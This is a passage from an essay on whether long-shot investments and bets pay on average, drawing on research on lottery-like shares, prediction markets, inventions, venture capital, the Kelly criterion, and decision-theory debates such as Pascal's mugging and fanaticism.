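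Sellers earned more when the cover began only 2 points below the current price, but they lost money on the longest odds, when it began 10 points below. Barberis and Huang's theory would suggest the opposite, since the most remote bet has the most lopsided payoff. The sellers' loss doesn't prove that buyers gained, because both sides pay to trade. The profit on the main version is also uncertain. Between 13% and 30% of it came from the general rise in share prices, and the plausible range for the rest narrowly included zero.

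### Lottery-like shares

Researchers have found a similar pattern in shares, with smaller differences. Alok Kumar's *Who Gambles in the Stock Market?* (2009) used customer records from a US discount brokerage in the 1990s. Kumar counted a share as lottery-like if it was cheap and its price moved sharply and lopsidedly for reasons particular to the company. Such shares tended to do worse than others, and poorer investors bought more of them relative to their means.

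In 2011, Turan Bali, Nusret Cakici and Robert Whitelaw used a simpler measure, a share's largest one-day gain in the previous month. In US data from 1962 to 2005, the 10% of shares with the largest such gains then earned over one percentage point a month less than the 10% with the smallest.

Barinov (2013), in *Stocks with Extreme Past Returns*, offers a rival explanation for these low returns. He argues that lottery-like shares hold up relatively well when the market suddenly becomes more volatile, so their owners are buying a kind of insurance. People who insure their houses also lose money on average, but they aren't gambling. If Barinov is right, the low returns are weaker evidence of a taste for lotteries, though they would still be worth accepting only for someone who needs the protection.

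### The stock market as a whole

Most US shares have done badly even though the stock market has done well. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) followed 29,754 US shares from 1926 to 2025. The median share lost 6.9% over its whole time on the market. Morningstar's *Why Most Stocks Aren’t Worth Owning* (2026) reports that only 41.17% of the shares beat Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. Yet the market as a whole earned 10.1% a year, against 3.3% for the bills.

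A few companies account for the difference. Bessembinder measures how much richer each company made its shareholders than Treasury bills would have. The net total is $91 trillion, and 46 of the 29,081 companies produced half of it. The top 1,082 companies, or 3.7%, produced as much as the whole net total. The gain has also become more concentrated, with 13 companies producing half of it from 2017 to 2025. The pattern also appears outside the United States, where 57.4% of shares trailed US Treasury bills between 1991 and 2020, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*

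An ordinary share's returns start out less skewed than a lottery ticket's, and much of their skewness comes from compounding. Suppose a share is equally likely to rise by 50% or fall by 40% each year. It gains 5% a year on average, so $1 grows to an average of $2.65 over 20 years. But a rise and a fall together turn $1 into 90 cents, so ten of each turn it into 35 cents, which is the median result. The buyer will therefore probably lose money, even though the share has a good expected value.

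Altria, the tobacco company, had the highest total return in Bessembinder's data. It turned $1 into about $4.4 million over a century, at 16.53% a year.

These results favour buying the whole market, which is different from buying a single young company. A person who picked 1,000 of the companies at random would have about a one-in-five chance of missing all 46 that created the most wealth. Young companies seem to have done worse than older ones. In the first six decades, an average of 61.2% of shares beat Treasury bills over a decade, compared with 47.9% in the last four. Bessembinder attributes part of the decline to the many young, small companies that joined the market in the 1970s and 1980s and failed. Barberis and Huang also point to the poor long-run returns on newly listed companies, much of whose value lies in growth that may never happen.

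### Cheap contracts on prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A contract that costs 5 cents is a long shot with a fixed prize, and buyers of such contracts break even if 5% of them pay out.

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studies Kalshi, a US prediction market, from its start in 2021 to April 2025. The data contain 313,972 prices for contracts on 12,403 events, from the last ten days before each market closed. On average, buyers of contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made small profits. The mispricing persisted in 2025 but was weaker than in 2024.

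Polymarket, another large prediction market, has a less consistent record. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had held the contract until it settled. For contracts bought at less than 10 cents, the result depends on how the returns are averaged.

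| What counts equally | Average return below 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Every dollar spent | −19.3% |
| Every contract | −6.3% |
| Every event | +4.1% |

Two imaginary events illustrate the change of sign. One has a single cheap contract that gains 40% on average, and the other has nine that each lose 20%. The average return is −14% over the ten contracts but +10% over the two events. On Polymarket, long shots had worse returns in events with many contracts and in the events that attracted the most money.

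The contract average applies to someone who puts the same sum into every cheap contract, and the event average applies to someone who divides a fixed sum among events. The dollar average is closest to what buyers as a group experienced, but it is the least certain because its 95% confidence interval includes zero. Long shots on cryptocurrency and politics lost money under the first two methods, while those on sports made money.

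Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also checked whether a group of regular gamblers bore the losses. The 10% of accounts with the strongest habit of buying long shots made 26.6% of the following month's cheap purchases, but earned about the same returns as other buyers. Experienced accounts also lost money on long shots.

Some buyers know more than others, so a bet priced as a long shot may not be one for them. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* found that 52% of long-shot bets on military and defence events won, compared with 25% for political bets in general. Winning bets on military events also clustered shortly before those markets closed, as they would if some buyers had inside information.

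### Small crypto tokens

Small crypto tokens seem like another test, because many cost a fraction of a cent and their price has no fixed limit. Most fail, and CoinGecko estimated in 2025 that more than half of the tokens it had tracked since 2021 had stopped trading. But the average return can't be worked out from the failure rate alone, because a buyer who put equal amounts into a hundred tokens would do well if one of them rose a thousandfold.

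That average is hard to calculate from published prices. A list of coins that still trade leaves out coins that failed. A token's last quoted price may also come from a sale of a few dollars, at a price nobody could have got for a large holding. Multiplying that price by the number of tokens would then count gains that no buyer could have collected.

### Independent inventions

The closest evidence for the valve comes from independent inventors. *The Return to Independent Invention* (Astebro, 2003) covers 1,091 inventions that their makers sent to a Canadian centre for evaluation between 1976 and 1993. Only 7% to 9% reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money, and six earned more than 1,400% a year. Someone who had invested in all 1,091 would have earned 11.4% a year before tax.

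If the inventions that never reached the market earned nothing, about 97% of the whole group failed to make a profit. The average return was still 11.4%, which was higher than the return on safe investments but lower than the long-run return on other high-risk investments. That could be too low for the risk, but it is not a loss, which is what a Powerball buyer should expect.

The result depends heavily on those six inventions. Six successes in 1,091 is a rate of 0.55%, but another 1,091 inventions with the same true chance of success might easily have produced three or ten. The data fit true rates from about 0.2% to 1.2%. If the valve belonged with these inventions and only a success of this size would pay its $200, a cautious buyer should use 0.2% as the lowest chance instead of 0.5%, which would reduce the stake's minimum expected value from $1 to 40 cents.

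Even that comparison is rough, because an annual rate of return doesn't show what multiple of its cost an invention earned. At 1,400% a year, $1 becomes $15 after one year and $225 after two. A buyer might also be able to do better than average, because Astebro found significantly higher returns in some classes of invention that people could have identified beforehand.

The average may have been positive despite so many failures partly because most of them cost little. Astebro (1998), in *Basic statistics on the success rate*, found that independent inventors spent about an eighth as much on development as established firms. Their inventions were four to eight times less likely to reach the market, but those that did earned gross profit margins of about 29%, similar to the drug industry's.

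### Founders and venture funds

Start-up founders get their shares partly in exchange for work. In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, Hall and Woodward (2010) studied founders whose companies had raised venture capital (money from funds that specialise in young companies). Over about 20 years, these founders received an average of $5.8 million in cash when they sold their companies or took them public. Almost three quarters received nothing, and a few received more than a billion dollars.

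The high average leaves out the founders' low salaries and the companies that never attracted a venture fund. Hall and Woodward compared the founders' rewards with those of a safe salaried job. The gamble was worth only slightly more than nothing to a founder with a moderate dislike of risk. Hall and Woodward (2007), in *The Incentives to Start New Companies*, explain that the usual venture contract pays founders only if the company succeeds.

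Venture funds can spread their money over many companies, so their returns are better evidence of whether the shares were good value. These returns are easy to overstate. Suppose a fund puts $1 into each of 100 companies. Five pay back $20 each, 15 pay back $2 each and the other 80 pay nothing. The fund gets back $130, or $1.30 for each dollar invested. But a researcher who saw only the 20 companies that were sold or listed on a stock market would calculate an average of $6.50 for each dollar.

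John Cochrane's *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (2005) estimated the size of this problem for US investments made from 1987 to 2000. Correcting for the missing companies lowered the average annual return from 698% to 59%. The lower figure still depends on a few enormous gains, and investors in the funds received less than that because the funds take fees.

Robert Harris, Tim Jenkinson and Steven Kaplan avoided part of the problem in 2014 by using the cash that investors had paid into funds and received from them. In their data, the average US venture fund that started in the 1990s beat the stock market, and the average fund from the 2000s trailed it. Funds in both decades bought shares with similar open-ended payoffs, so the shape of the payoff doesn't explain the change. It probably happened partly because investors were putting far more money into start-ups by the end of the 1990s,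 which raised the price of a stake.

### Patent renewals and staged funding

Patent owners repeatedly decide whether to pay to renew their patents, and those decisions contain information about the patents' value. Pakes used records of renewals after the Second World War in France, Britain and Germany, where the yearly fee generally rose as a patent aged.

An owner who pays a $100 renewal fee presumably thinks that another year of protection, with the right to renew again, is worth at least $100. If owners renew 600 out of 1,000 patents at that fee, they must value the 1,000 patents at $60 or more on average. This is the one-scenario bound from earlier, with the share of patents renewed in place of the chance of success.

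The bound can be far too low, because the owner of a patent worth $10 million pays the same $100 as the owner of one worth $200. Pakes therefore had to assume a shape for the distribution of values and fit it to how renewals fell as fees rose. In his model, owners can learn more about a patent before each renewal decision. Like later work, the fitted model implies that most patents are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. But it estimates a patent's value once the invention exists and doesn't subtract the cost of the research, so it doesn't give the return on inventing.

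Venture funds create a similar series of decisions by paying in stages. Suppose the valve project needs $2 in total, but an investor can first pay 50 cents for a factory trial and then decide whether to pay the other $1.50. Every valve that would succeed passes the trial, and so does one in five that would fail.

| Chance of success | Expected value of the payoff | Cost if committed | Average cost in stages |
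|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1 | $2 | $0.81 |
| 3% | $6 | $2 | $0.84 |

If the investor must commit all the money at once, the minimum expected value of $1 is well below the cost. If the investor can commit it in stages, the same minimum is 19 cents above the average cost, so the investment is worth making at every probability in the range. Staging doesn't change the size or probability of the payoff, but it lowers the average cost because the investor avoids spending $1.50 on most of the failures.

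The trial is worth its price only if it screens out enough of the bad valves. If half of them passed, the average cost of investing in stages would be about $1.25 at the lowest probability, and the investor could no longer be sure of making a profit on average.

A small shareholder may get little from this arrangement. The fund decides whether to continue, and when it invests more it usually receives new shares, which reduces earlier owners' share of the company.

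### Similar odds, opposite returns

Several of these groups had very low chances of success and very different average results.

| Long shot | How often it paid | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi contracts at 10 cents or less | Less than half as often as needed to break even | Loss of over 60% |
| Independent inventions | About 3% made a profit | Gain of 11.4% a year |
| Founders with venture funding | Just over a quarter got some cash | $5.8 million each |
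| Cash WinFall tickets in a roll-down | About 1 in 800 matched four numbers | Gain of about 23% |

The table shows that long shots don't always lose on average. It can't show which feature made the difference, because an invention and a Kalshi contract differ in almost every way, including how long the money is tied up, who can buy them and whether the "price" includes somebody's work. The figures also measure different things, since the 11.4% is a yearly rate while the 60% is the loss on a single bet.

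Comparisons within one market are more reliable. On Polymarket, a sports contract and a political contract that each cost 5 cents have the same prize and the same possible loss. If buyers of one kind gain on average and buyers of the other lose, the first kind must win more often.

The price a buyer gets can depend on patience. On Kalshi, a "maker" offers a price and waits, and a "taker" accepts somebody else's offer. Bürgi and colleagues found that makers lost 9.64% on the average contract and takers lost 31.46%. Part of the gap is because makers bought fewer very cheap contracts. But takers also did worse on the cheap ones, and they paid fees that makers didn't. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, found something similar on Polymarket, where successful traders mostly posted offers and unsuccessful ones mostly accepted them.

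Kalshi's long shots were overpriced even in its busiest markets, although competition ought to remove such gaps. One reason is that traders who bet against long shots, which would help correct the price, earn only a small percentage return even when buyers lose a large percentage. Suppose a 5-cent contract wins only 3% of the time. Its buyer loses 40% on average. A trader who takes the other side pays 95 cents and wins 97% of the time, for an average gain of only 2.1% before fees.

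Shares are also risky and costly to bet against. Barberis and Huang allowed such bets in their example, and buyers of the lopsided security still earned 4.6 percentage points less than they would have from a safe investment. With ten similar securities, a person betting against all of them could still lose a very large amount if a few paid off together. With 200, that risk would be small enough for much of the overpricing to disappear.

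Skill clearly helps some people, but it is hard to identify in advance. Akey and colleagues found that the top 1% of profitable Polymarket users took 76.5% of profits. However, luck would also produce a small group of very successful bettors in a market of millions, and success persisted only modestly from one month to the next. The military bets are better evidence of knowledge, because their 52% success rate is hard to explain by luck. The Cash WinFall syndicates had a different kind of skill. They couldn't predict the numbers, but they could calculate when tickets were cheap.

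The right to stop has the weakest evidence of the four. It raises a project's value in theory, and both venture funds and patent owners use it, but no comparison here isolates its effect. Astebro's inventors earned less on average than early-stage venture funds. Staged funding may not explain this gap, because the funds also chose among many founders, backed later and larger projects, and gave advice, and their published returns may leave out failures. Venture funds also had the right to stop throughout the 2000s, when the average fund trailed the stock market.

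### The dispute over open-ended payoffs

Taleb argues that long-shot bias belongs to artificial bets with a known upper limit, but it also appears in investments without one. The prediction markets fit his view fairly well, since their contracts can't pay more than $1 and the cheap ones usually lost. But an option to buy a share has no fixed upper limit, and Boyer and Vorkink found that more lopsided options earned less. LeCompte adds that options to sell, whose payoff is limited because a share can't fall below zero, did better than options to buy. Lottery-like shares, which also have no upper limit, had low returns too.

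Taleb could reply that a few weeks is too short for an open-ended payoff to matter. A share rarely rises a hundredfold before an option expires, so an option to buy it behaves much like a bet with a limited prize. This is a fair objection to using weekly options as evidence about a company that might take 20 years to succeed. It is less convincing for lottery-like shares, because their owners could keep them as long as they liked. Researchers usually measured those shares' returns over the following month, though.

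His critics have their own difficulty with the stock market as a whole. Most shares trailed Treasury bills and the gains had no fixed limit, yet someone who bought the whole market earned 10.1% a year. So a high failure rate and an open-ended payoff can accompany a good average return. This doesn't show that the lack of a limit made shares cheap, because shareholders also need a reward for the risk that the whole market will fall, and the most lottery-like shares did worse than the rest.

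The record for inventions is closer to what Taleb has in mind, and it is the hardest to interpret. So much of the return came from six successes that one more huge success could have raised the 11.4% a great deal. Taleb can fairly say that 1,091 inventions are too few to rule out a much higher true average, but that also makes them too few to show that inventions are a bargain.

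## How much should be staked when the expected value is favourable?

The Canadian inventions returned 11.4% a year on average, but someone who had put all their savings into one would probably have lost everything. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 1997) separates finding a favourable bet from deciding how much to stake on it.

Suppose a venture has a 2% chance of returning 100 times the stake, and a lottery ticket has a 1-in-100-million chance of returning 200 million times the stake. Both pay nothing otherwise, so each returns an average of $2 for every $1 staked. A buyer who cared only about expected value would be indifferent between them and would stake everything she owned on either.

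### The Kelly fraction

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who can repeatedly make favourable bets. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, but the first loss leaves the gambler broke. Kelly instead proposed staking the fraction of current wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Each bet multiplies wealth by some number, and the logarithms of these numbers add up, so over many bets their average settles close to its expected value.

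Let f be the fraction of wealth staked, p the chance of winning and b the net winnings per dollar staked. The venture returns $100 for $1, so its b is 99. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the expected change in the logarithm is

p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

At the best fraction, staking slightly more neither raises nor lowers this amount, which means that

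pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f)

Solving for f gives

f = p − (1 − p)/b

If the answer is negative, the gambler should stake nothing.

| | Venture | Ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 2% | 1 in 100 million |
| Average return per $1 | $2 | $2 |
| Kelly fraction | 1.01% | 5 billionths |
| Stake for someone with $100,000 | $1,010 | A twentieth of a cent |
| Independent bets for an even chance of at least one win | 35 | 69 million |

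Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, express this formula as the average profit per dollar staked divided by b. Both bets have an average profit of $1 per dollar, so f is 1/b, and a winning stake earns a profit equal to the buyer's whole wealth. If it won, either the $1,010 stake or the twentieth of a cent would turn $100,000 into $200,000. The ticket's stake can be so small because its prize is so large.

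The Kelly fraction is always smaller than p, even if an open-ended payoff makes b enormous. Someone with $100,000 should never put more than $2,000 into a venture with a 2% chance of success, or more than a tenth of a cent into a 1-in-100-million ticket.

### Staking too much

Suppose people with $100,000 each back 100 independent ventures, one after another. The median is the result that half of them beat.

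| Share of wealth staked each time | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01% | $273,000 | $148,000 |
| 10% | $1.4 billion | $390 |

The $1.4 billion average comes from a few people who win many times. Anyone who keeps staking more than about 2.5% of their wealth on such ventures will almost certainly end up poorer in the long run, even though each bet doubles the money staked on average.

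The Kelly stake is also risky, with a 40% chance of leaving less than $100,000 after the 100 ventures. Kelly accepted that if the betting stops after a fixed number of rounds, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune. He also described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should choose the bet with the highest expected value.

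### The diminishing value of money

Kelly's argument was about long-run growth, not about how much people value money. Daniel Bernoulli had arrived at the logarithm in 1738 by supposing that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's wealth. Bernoulli's reason applies even to someone who bets only once.

For a buyer with $100,000 who values money in this way, a $1 stake in the venture is worth almost exactly $2, because winning $100 would barely change her wealth. A $1 ticket is worth about 0.8 cents. Each extra dollar matters less to her as she gets richer, so the $200 million prize is worth only as much to her as $760,000 would be if every dollar mattered as much as one does at her current wealth.

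A minimum expected value above the price therefore doesn't make a purchase worthwhile for every buyer. At Moldbug's one-in-a-million chance, a 90-cent bitcoin had a minimum expected value of $4.76, but it would have been worth only about 39 cents to this buyer. Someone with $1 million would have valued it at about $1.75 and could reasonably have bought one. The earlier comparisons of $2 lottery tickets counted every dollar of the prize equally, which is a fair approximation only for a buyer whose wealth is large compared with the prize.

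Many people are more cautious than Bernoulli's rule implies. *Buying a Dream, Losing a Future* (Haghani and White, 2025), an article on a wealth manager's website, considers a household with $5,000 of discretionary income. The household pays $2, the expected value, for a ticket with a 1-in-100-million chance of $200 million. With an ordinary degree of risk aversion, buying the ticket is as bad for the household as losing $1.99995. With the same risk aversion, even an infinite prize at those odds would be worth only a two-hundredth of a cent.

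Haghani and White then assume that a poor household likes risk until its income reaches $50,000. It would accept a coin toss that either raises its income by 30% or reduces it to zero. Even this household should refuse a ticket with an expected value of ten times its price, because most of the prize would be income above $50,000, where it no longer likes risk.

### The number of bets

The chance of at least one win in n independent bets is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which passes one half after 35 ventures or about 69 million tickets. A venture fund can back 35 companies, but Kelly's gambler, who bets a dollar a week, would need to buy these tickets for about 1.3 million years to have an even chance of winning. The advice to choose the highest expected value is therefore of little use to him here.

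Reinvesting doesn't help much. A buyer who always staked the Kelly fraction would typically double her wealth after about 177 ventures, or 359 million tickets. A 1992 analysis of Kelly betting on unpopular lotto numbers also found a positive expected return, but *Does it Pay to Buy the Pot in the Canadian 6/49 Lotto?* reports that reliable gains would take millions of years.

These figures assume the bets are independent. Start-ups often fail together when funding dries up or a shared technology disappoints, so 35 similar companies may offer much less protection than 35 unrelated ones.

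Pooling can make up for the shortage of bets. If a syndicate buys 2 million different tickets in one drawing at odds of 1 in 100 million each, it has a 2% chance of winning. If it wins and nobody else does, a $1 share pays $100. This is the same payoff as the venture's, so a member with $100,000 should stake $1,010 in the syndicate but only a twentieth of a cent on her own ticket.

Abrams and Garibaldi found a similar effect in the Texas drawing with a 30% expected return. They compared assets by average return and variance (how widely returns spread around the average) instead of using Kelly's method. The variance of a single ticket's weekly return was about 40 billion times that of the S&P 500 index.

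An investor with $1,000 should therefore put less than 50 cents into these tickets unless she can join a syndicate that buys about 145,000 of them or more. Abrams and Garibaldi round that stake down to nothing. Variance is a crude measure for long shots because it penalises a huge gain just like a huge loss, but the Kelly formula leads to much the same conclusion. Under it, she would stake roughly a thousandth of a cent alone and about $1.50 in a syndicate of that size.

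### When the chance of success is uncertain

Nobody publishes a venture's chance of success, p, so the buyer has to estimate it. If the venture returns 100 times the stake, the Kelly fraction is (100p − 1)/99.

| Chance of success | Stake for someone with $100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | Nothing |
| 1.2% | $202 |
| 2% | $1,010 |
| 4% | $3,030 |

A buyer who thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 3% can use the average, 2%, and stake $1,010. For a single bet, the expected logarithm of wealth depends only on the average value of p, so uncertainty about p doesn't by itself reduce the stake.

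A buyer who follows the highest-minimum rule uses the lowest chance instead. If the evidence supports a range of 1.2% to 4%, she stakes $202. If the bottom of the range falls to 1%, the minimum expected value equals the price and she stakes nothing, however high the top is. The cautious stake is zero exactly when the minimum does not exceed the price. For the valve, whose lowest chance is 0.5%, the cautious stake is zero at $2 a share and about $100 in total at 80 cents a share.

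Ziemba and MacLean warn that the Kelly stake is very sensitive to errors in the estimated return. Suppose a buyer believes the chance of success is 2% and therefore stakes 1.01% of her wealth on each venture. If the chance is really 1%, she will typically lose about 0.3% of her wealth per bet. Many investors therefore stake only half the Kelly fraction, which still gives about 80% of the full stake's growth if the 2% estimate is right.

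Ziemba and MacLean also describe an investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai that had an 80% chance of at least doubling his money, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. If success exactly doubles the money, the average profit is 79 cents per dollar. That is less than the venture's $1, yet the Kelly fraction is 97.5%. Pabrai invested 10%. Ziemba and MacLean think a stake well below 97.5% was appropriate, partly because he might have misjudged the probabilities.

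### Pascal's mugging

Bernoulli's rule makes tiny chances of vast wealth unattractive because extra money is worth less to people as they get richer. The rule doesn't have this effect when each extra unit of the payoff is worth as much as the last.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The 10 livres in it are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so handing over the wallet brings an expected 100 happy days in exchange for one. Pascal values every happy day equally and has no aversion to risk, so he hands it over.

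Pascal had given a better answer earlier in the conversation. When the mugger offered ten times the contents of the wallet, Pascal thought there might be a 1-in-1,000 chance of seeing the money. When the offer rose to 2,000 times, he replied that the chance was now much lower. Similarly, if a founder promises a payoff ten times larger without new evidence, buyers should usually lower their estimate of the chance of receiving it. But this defence works against the mugger only if the chance falls at least as fast as the promised payoff grows.

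### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. In some situations, people who always follow expected value will very likely end up needlessly poor or close to death.

It is difficult to decide which probabilities count as very small. The blog post *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists several proposed thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion.

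| Bet | Chance | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture | 1 in 50 | Count | Count | Count |
| Valve, lowest estimate | 1 in 200 | Count | Count | Count |
| Moldbug's bitcoin | 1 in a million | Ignore | Ignore | Count |
| Lottery ticket | 1 in 100 million | Ignore | Ignore | Count |
| Pascal's mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |

A threshold also causes trouble when a bet has many possible outcomes. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars, starting at −$1. With 100,000 equally likely amounts, the average payoff is about $50,000, but each amount has only a 1 in 100,000 chance. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each amount separately would ignore them all. She would also value 2 million lottery tickets at nothing if she considered them one at a time, but would count their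 combined 2% chance if she considered them together.

More careful versions of the rule can avoid Pruss's example. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version either lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate decisions or produces circular preferences, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes small known chances, such as a lottery's published odds, from low degrees of belief that reflect ignorance about how the world works. Someone who ignored only the latter would count the lottery's 1 in 100 million in full but ignore Moldbug's one in a million. Owners of speculative holdings usually want the reverse, because under this rule the lack of known odds would count against their holdings.

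### The cost of every answer

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good that is certain. Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson compares two ways to donate £1,500. Spending it on malaria nets would probably save a life. The other option is a project to simulate brains so that valuable life can continue indefinitely, which is probably physically impossible but might have the higher expected value.

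*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Wilkinson objects that if extra good matters less as the total amount of good in the world grows, the right donation today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which our choices can't affect. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must turn down some very attractive trades.

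In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has an unattractive consequence. Suppose a dying person is certain of one more happy year, and can repeatedly make a trade that multiplies the number of years by ten but cuts the chance of getting them by 0.1%. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 trades the chance is below 1 in 10²¹, and the person will almost certainly die at once.

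In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, someone who makes every trade is reckless, and someone who stops is timid because she gives up an enormous possible gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to hold that each trade is an improvement but the last position isn't better than the first, which means rejecting the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

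For a person's own money, timidity seems the easiest of the three to accept. Someone with $100,000 who started with a certain gain of $100,000 and followed Bernoulli's rule would stop after about 1,000 such trades, with a 37% chance of success. By then, ten times as much money would improve her life too little to justify even a small extra risk. Wilkinson's Egyptian objection fails here because the value of a prize can reasonably depend on how rich the winner already is. One commenter in the forum thread *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* similarly accepts fanaticism about moral value but finds it plausible that the value of a payoff to oneself has an upper limit.

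Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* defends maximizing expected value in moral decisions by arguing that, over a long series of choices, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to choose the highest expected value every time. For investors, this is a much stronger argument for backing a series of ventures than for buying a series of lottery tickets, because someone who buys 1,000 tickets, each with a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, still has a 99.999% chance of never winning.

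### Tiny probabilities in early-stage bets

The venture and the valve have chances of success far above every proposed threshold, so a critic can't dismiss either as a case of Pascal's mugging. The diminishing value of money also matters little for small stakes in either. Their buyers have more reason to worry about misjudging the odds, staking too much and making too few independent bets. The dispute over tiny probabilities does apply to a claim that a new token has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming the world's money.

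It can also apply to an ordinary company with an open-ended payoff, because much of the expected value may come from very rare outcomes. For the Pareto holding with a tail exponent of 1.1 and an average payoff of $11, the largest payoffs, with a combined chance of 1 in 10,000, account for 43% of that average. A buyer using Buffon's threshold would ignore them, value the holding at about $6.24 and refuse to pay $8. With Monton's threshold, she would value it at about $10.55 and buy.
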